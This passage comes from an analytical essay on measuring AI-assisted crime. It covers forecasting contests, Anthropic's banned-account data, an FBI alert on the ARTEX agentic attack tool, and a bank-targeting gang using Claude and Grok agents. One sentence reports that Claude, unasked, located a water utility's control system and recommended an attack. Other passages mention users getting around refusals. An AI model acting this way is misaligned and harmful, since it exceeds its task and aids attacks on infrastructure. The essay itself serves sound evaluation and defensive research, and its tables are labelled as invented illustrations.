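The other complaint is that some criteria for targets and guardians are close to true by definition, while others depend on what the offender perceives. An example of the first kind is that nobody can steal something that is impossible to steal. With the second kind, the theory predicts that people offend when a crime looks easy and safe, which rational choice and deterrence theories already predict. Steinmetz still finds the theory extremely useful for describing crime, and recommends calling it an "approach", as its founders first did.

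Felson (2025), in *Twelve Tests for Tautology, Applied to the Routine Activity Approach*, replied that the 1979 paper passes all twelve tests, which include timing, separability and experiment. Felson co-wrote the 1979 paper, so this assessment is not neutral.

Evaluators can leave that dispute unsettled and use the theory as a list of things to measure, as Steinmetz recommends. They can fix the measures before they know the outcome. Suppose an evaluator finds 500 firms that telephone suppliers to confirm new bank details and 500 similar firms that don't. In January the evaluator publishes a prediction that false invoices will succeed at least three times as often against the firms that don't telephone. By December, 20 of those firms have lost money, compared with 18 of the firms that do telephone. The prediction has failed, because the ratio is 1.1 and its 95% confidence interval, about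 0.6 to 2.1, is entirely below three.

The evaluator might then discover that the 18 firms had called the number printed on the false invoice. This would suggest a new hypothesis to test on next year's frauds, but this year's prediction would still count as a failure.

A test can also separate guardianship from deterrence. If the fraudster doesn't know which firms check by telephone, the checks can't deter anyone, so any difference in losses must come from clerks who interrupt the fraud. The evaluator could then tell the fraudster which firms check and see how many attempts move elsewhere.

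### A fair forecasting contest

Researchers could use the same principle to test whether the three conditions predict crime better than capability scores do. Nobody appears to have made this comparison, so what follows is a proposal.

The organisers would randomly divide forecasters into two groups and give both the same past crime records and the capability scores of current AI models. One group would also see measurements of offenders, targets and guardians. Both groups would register their forecasts publicly on the same day. Six months later, people who hadn't seen the forecasts would sort the recorded incidents by type of offender, target and method.

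The next table gives invented forecasts of how AI-assisted payment frauds will divide among four categories. The score is the sum of the squared errors in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Offender, target and method | Capability scores only | All three conditions | Same as last period | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone fraudster, small firm, e-mail | 25% | 35% | 45% | 50% |
| Lone fraudster, small firm, cloned voice | 40% | 25% | 10% | 15% |
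| Gang, large firm, e-mail | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Gang, large firm, cloned voice | 25% | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Score | 1,450 | 350 | 150 | – |

The forecast from all three conditions is much more accurate than the one from capability scores, but copying the previous period's figures is more accurate than either. Without the column of copied figures, the organisers would have declared the theory a success.

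The simple forecast will do badly when AI changes what criminals do, which is when people most need a forecast. The contest should therefore run for several periods, including some that follow a major new model. Forecasters should also predict the total number of incidents, because the shares could stay the same while the total triples. Since one active gang can account for a whole category, the organisers should count campaigns as well as victims.

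### Anthropic's banned accounts

This check is only as reliable as the records it uses, and some of the most detailed records come from AI companies. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observations of user activity to techniques in the ATT&CK catalogue.

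Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for the actual or potential damage.

Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of them (67%) used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others inside a network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique predicted a high score as well. Guru and colleagues conclude that the highest-risk users stand out because they use AI for hands-on work inside a network they have already entered.

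Skill was a weak predictor of the rest of the score, with a correlation of 0.28, so it explained about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques was about as weak a predictor, with a correlation of 0.27. The spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more. A count of techniques doesn't measure how much of the attack the spies had automated.

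These findings describe Anthropic's own score, which Guru and colleagues did not compare with later crimes. They rightly removed skill from the score before testing whether skill predicted it. But they write that techniques such as lateral movement carry the highest risk weight in their scoring, so part of the link between those techniques and a high score may be built in.

The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the rise. They also included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, and these may differ from the other accounts Anthropic banned.

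For a forecasting contest, the data would be useful mainly for sorting incidents by method. The published figures give little information about who the targets were, what protected them, or how many attacks succeeded.

### The FBI's warning about ARTEX

Police warnings contain more detail about targets. On 13 November 2026 the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to look for weaknesses in a network and exploit them. Its developer said it was for authorised security tests. Criminals were using ARTEX by August, according to the alert as reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026). Some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

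The alert gives figures for two examples. Attackers stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. An attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 other organisations, though that figure is not a count of break-ins.

The FBI also mentions more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels that were visible on the internet. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) attributes that number to the security company Censys. An analyst who found it in both places would therefore have only one source.

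The control panels are also a poor measure of crime, because some belong to researchers and legitimate security testers. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports a later count of 8,427 panels, of which 7,596 first appeared after the developer withdrew the tool on 8 October. The increase suggests that withdrawing the tool failed to stop its spread, since copies were already available elsewhere.

In December the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) widened the bureau's warning to other AI attack tools, but did not give the number of incidents. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the FBI did not name the agencies attacked or announce any arrests. CISA, a separate US cybersecurity agency, referred only to "numerous" attacks.

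Even the wording of official records can affect a count. Skinner explains that the FBI now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order. A researcher who searches those records for "AI" could miss these attacks and conclude that they have become rarer.

### Attacks on Latin American banks

In October 2026 several outlets reported that a criminal group called CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 Latin American financial institutions. According to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*, the group stole passwords and details from all of them. But The Information's earlier report, *Hackers Used Claude and Grok to Fully Automate Attacks on Banks*, described the institutions as "targets".

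Both accounts rest on research by Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents. Straiker's *CARLIY0S* describes a 24 September copy of the group's database, which held 4,493 records that included 2,911 e-mail addresses and 903 account numbers. Straiker also found more than 270 reports from the group's system on weaknesses in its targets.

None of these figures is a number of victims. As Smith (2026) explains in *CyberCartel Pointed Claude and Grok Agents at 400+ Banks*, Straiker did not check the outcome for any individual target, and it has not disclosed how many targets the group broke into or how much money those targets lost. The correct entry for a contest would be more than 400 targets and an unknown number of successes. If Straiker publishes the outcomes, the case could be unusually valuable, because crime records seldom include the targets that escaped.

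Another danger is counting the same crime twice. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracks two AI-assisted campaigns in Latin America. Trend Micro's *Vibe Hacking* also describes two there, under different names. These might be four campaigns or only two, so an analyst would have to compare the technical evidence before adding them up.

### What the records leave out

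An AI company can see only its own users. Guru and colleagues found 8.6% less phishing in the second half of their study, but the phishers may have moved to another model. The FBI found that criminals with ARTEX mostly used Chinese models, which Anthropic can't monitor. SiliconANGLE's *Criminals have moved AI out of testing and into daily use* (2026) describes criminals who run models without safeguards on private systems. Flashpoint, the security company that did the research, calls the result a "major visibility gap", but it sells information about such criminals.

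Victims report only some of the crimes against them, and often don't know that a crime has happened. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and Fixed Intel reports that 78% of them were unaware of the fraud. The FBI was looking for people who were still being deceived, so the percentage for all victims is probably lower. Firms also have a reason to stay silent, since customers may leave a bank that admits to a break-in.

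Investigators also find it hard to prove that an offender used AI. Victims reported losing $8.6 billion to investment scams in 2025, and iTnews reports that the FBI linked $632 million of this, about 7%, to AI. The true share could be much higher, since victims often can't tell whether AI was involved. Technical evidence can also miss AI use. ARTEX sometimes leaves its name in a victim's logs, but the FBI warns that attackers can change such labels, so investigators will mostly identify attackers who don't change them.

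Successful prevention is the hardest thing to count because it usually leaves no incident to record. Suppose fraudsters make 5,000 attempts against firms that telephone their suppliers, of which 1% succeed, and 125 attempts against firms that don't, of which 40% succeed. The police record 50 frauds in each group. Telephoning looks useless in the crime figures, even though it makes an attempt 40 times less likely to succeed.

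A few records include failures. ThreatDown's *The AI era of cybercrime has arrived* (2026) describes an attacker with no experience of industrial systems who used Claude to gather information in Mexico. Claude found a water utility's control system without being asked and recommended an attack, which failed. Fixed Intel reports that the FBI froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that fraudsters tried to take in the 2025 cases where it intervened. Banks and AI companies could make such records much more useful by publishing how many attempts they stop, even without naming anyone.

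Statisticians can partly correct for missing cases by comparing two lists. If a bank knows of 200 frauds, the police know of 150, and 60 are on both lists, the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500. The lists contain 290 different frauds, so about 210 are missing from both. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a fraud more likely to be on the other. But banks often tell victims to call the police, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

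Under-reporting distorts a contest about shares less than one about totals, provided that victims in every category report equally often. Reporting rates probably differ between categories, so the organisers should repeat the scoring with several plausible rates and see whether the same forecast still wins.

### When to test again

An evaluation result can go out of date well before anyone has enough crime records to check it. ARTEX's developer released it in July 2026, criminals were using it by August, and the FBI issued its alert in November. A laboratory that tested once a year could have missed the whole episode, so evaluators should also retest when something important changes.

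| Change | Example | What to run again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | An open-weight model matches the one in the last test | The attack on every type of firm |
| New or weaker safeguards | An AI company starts to check identities, or users find a way around its refusals | Attempts to get help, including the time they take |
| A newly common attack | Fraudsters follow the invoice with a call in a cloned voice | The crime script, and then any guardian that the new method might fool |
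| A drop in cost | An attempt costs £1.50 instead of £3 | Targets that were previously too small to be worth attacking |

Evaluators should decide in advance how large a change must be to matter. For cost, the sensible threshold is the point at which another group of targets becomes profitable. In the earlier example of small clubs, an attempt was worth £2 on average, so the clubs would still be unprofitable targets if the cost of an attempt fell from £20 to £10, but would become profitable if it fell from £3 to £1.50.

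The relevant cost is what the offender pays, which may be far below the advertised price. Greig describes Amazon research on groups that used ARTEX to steal access keys for AI models, then used the stolen keys to run the search for more keys. This made AI almost free for those groups, but advertised prices would not have shown the change.

Each retest should include the old model alongside the new one. If the old model also does better than it did last time, somebody has probably changed the imitation firm.

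### Records that reveal displacement

When a safeguard blocks an offender, evaluators need to know what the offender does next. In a laboratory they can record this directly. Outside it, AI companies, banks and police would each have to keep part of the record:

- the date of each attempt, and a code for the offender that stays the same across accounts
- the type of target and the method
- the model, and how the offender reached it, such as through an ordinary account, a stolen key or their own computer
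- the step at which the attempt stopped, and who or what stopped it
- what the offender tried next, and how much later.

The last item matters because a refusal may not end the attack. When a model refused to help CyberCartel, the group's system used attack code that somebody had written earlier. A company that counted only its refusals would have recorded this as prevented misuse.

To estimate how much crime has moved, an evaluator needs figures from before and after the change, and a comparison group that the change didn't affect. Suppose one AI company bans many fraudsters, while invoice frauds without AI fall by 10% over the same period for other reasons. The evaluator calculates the expected figures by assuming that AI-assisted frauds would also have fallen by 10% without the ban.

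| Invoice frauds | Before the ban | Expected without the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the company's model | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| With other models | 50 | 45 | 75 |
| Total | 150 | 135 | 115 |

The ban prevented only about 20 frauds overall, although the company could say that frauds with its model fell by 60. Of those 60, 10 would have disappeared anyway. The ban removed the other 50, but frauds with other models were 30 higher than expected. Comparing the totals alone would give the same figure of 20, but recording which model was used also suggests that most of the missing fraud moved to competitors, so the company can't solve the problem by banning more of its own users.
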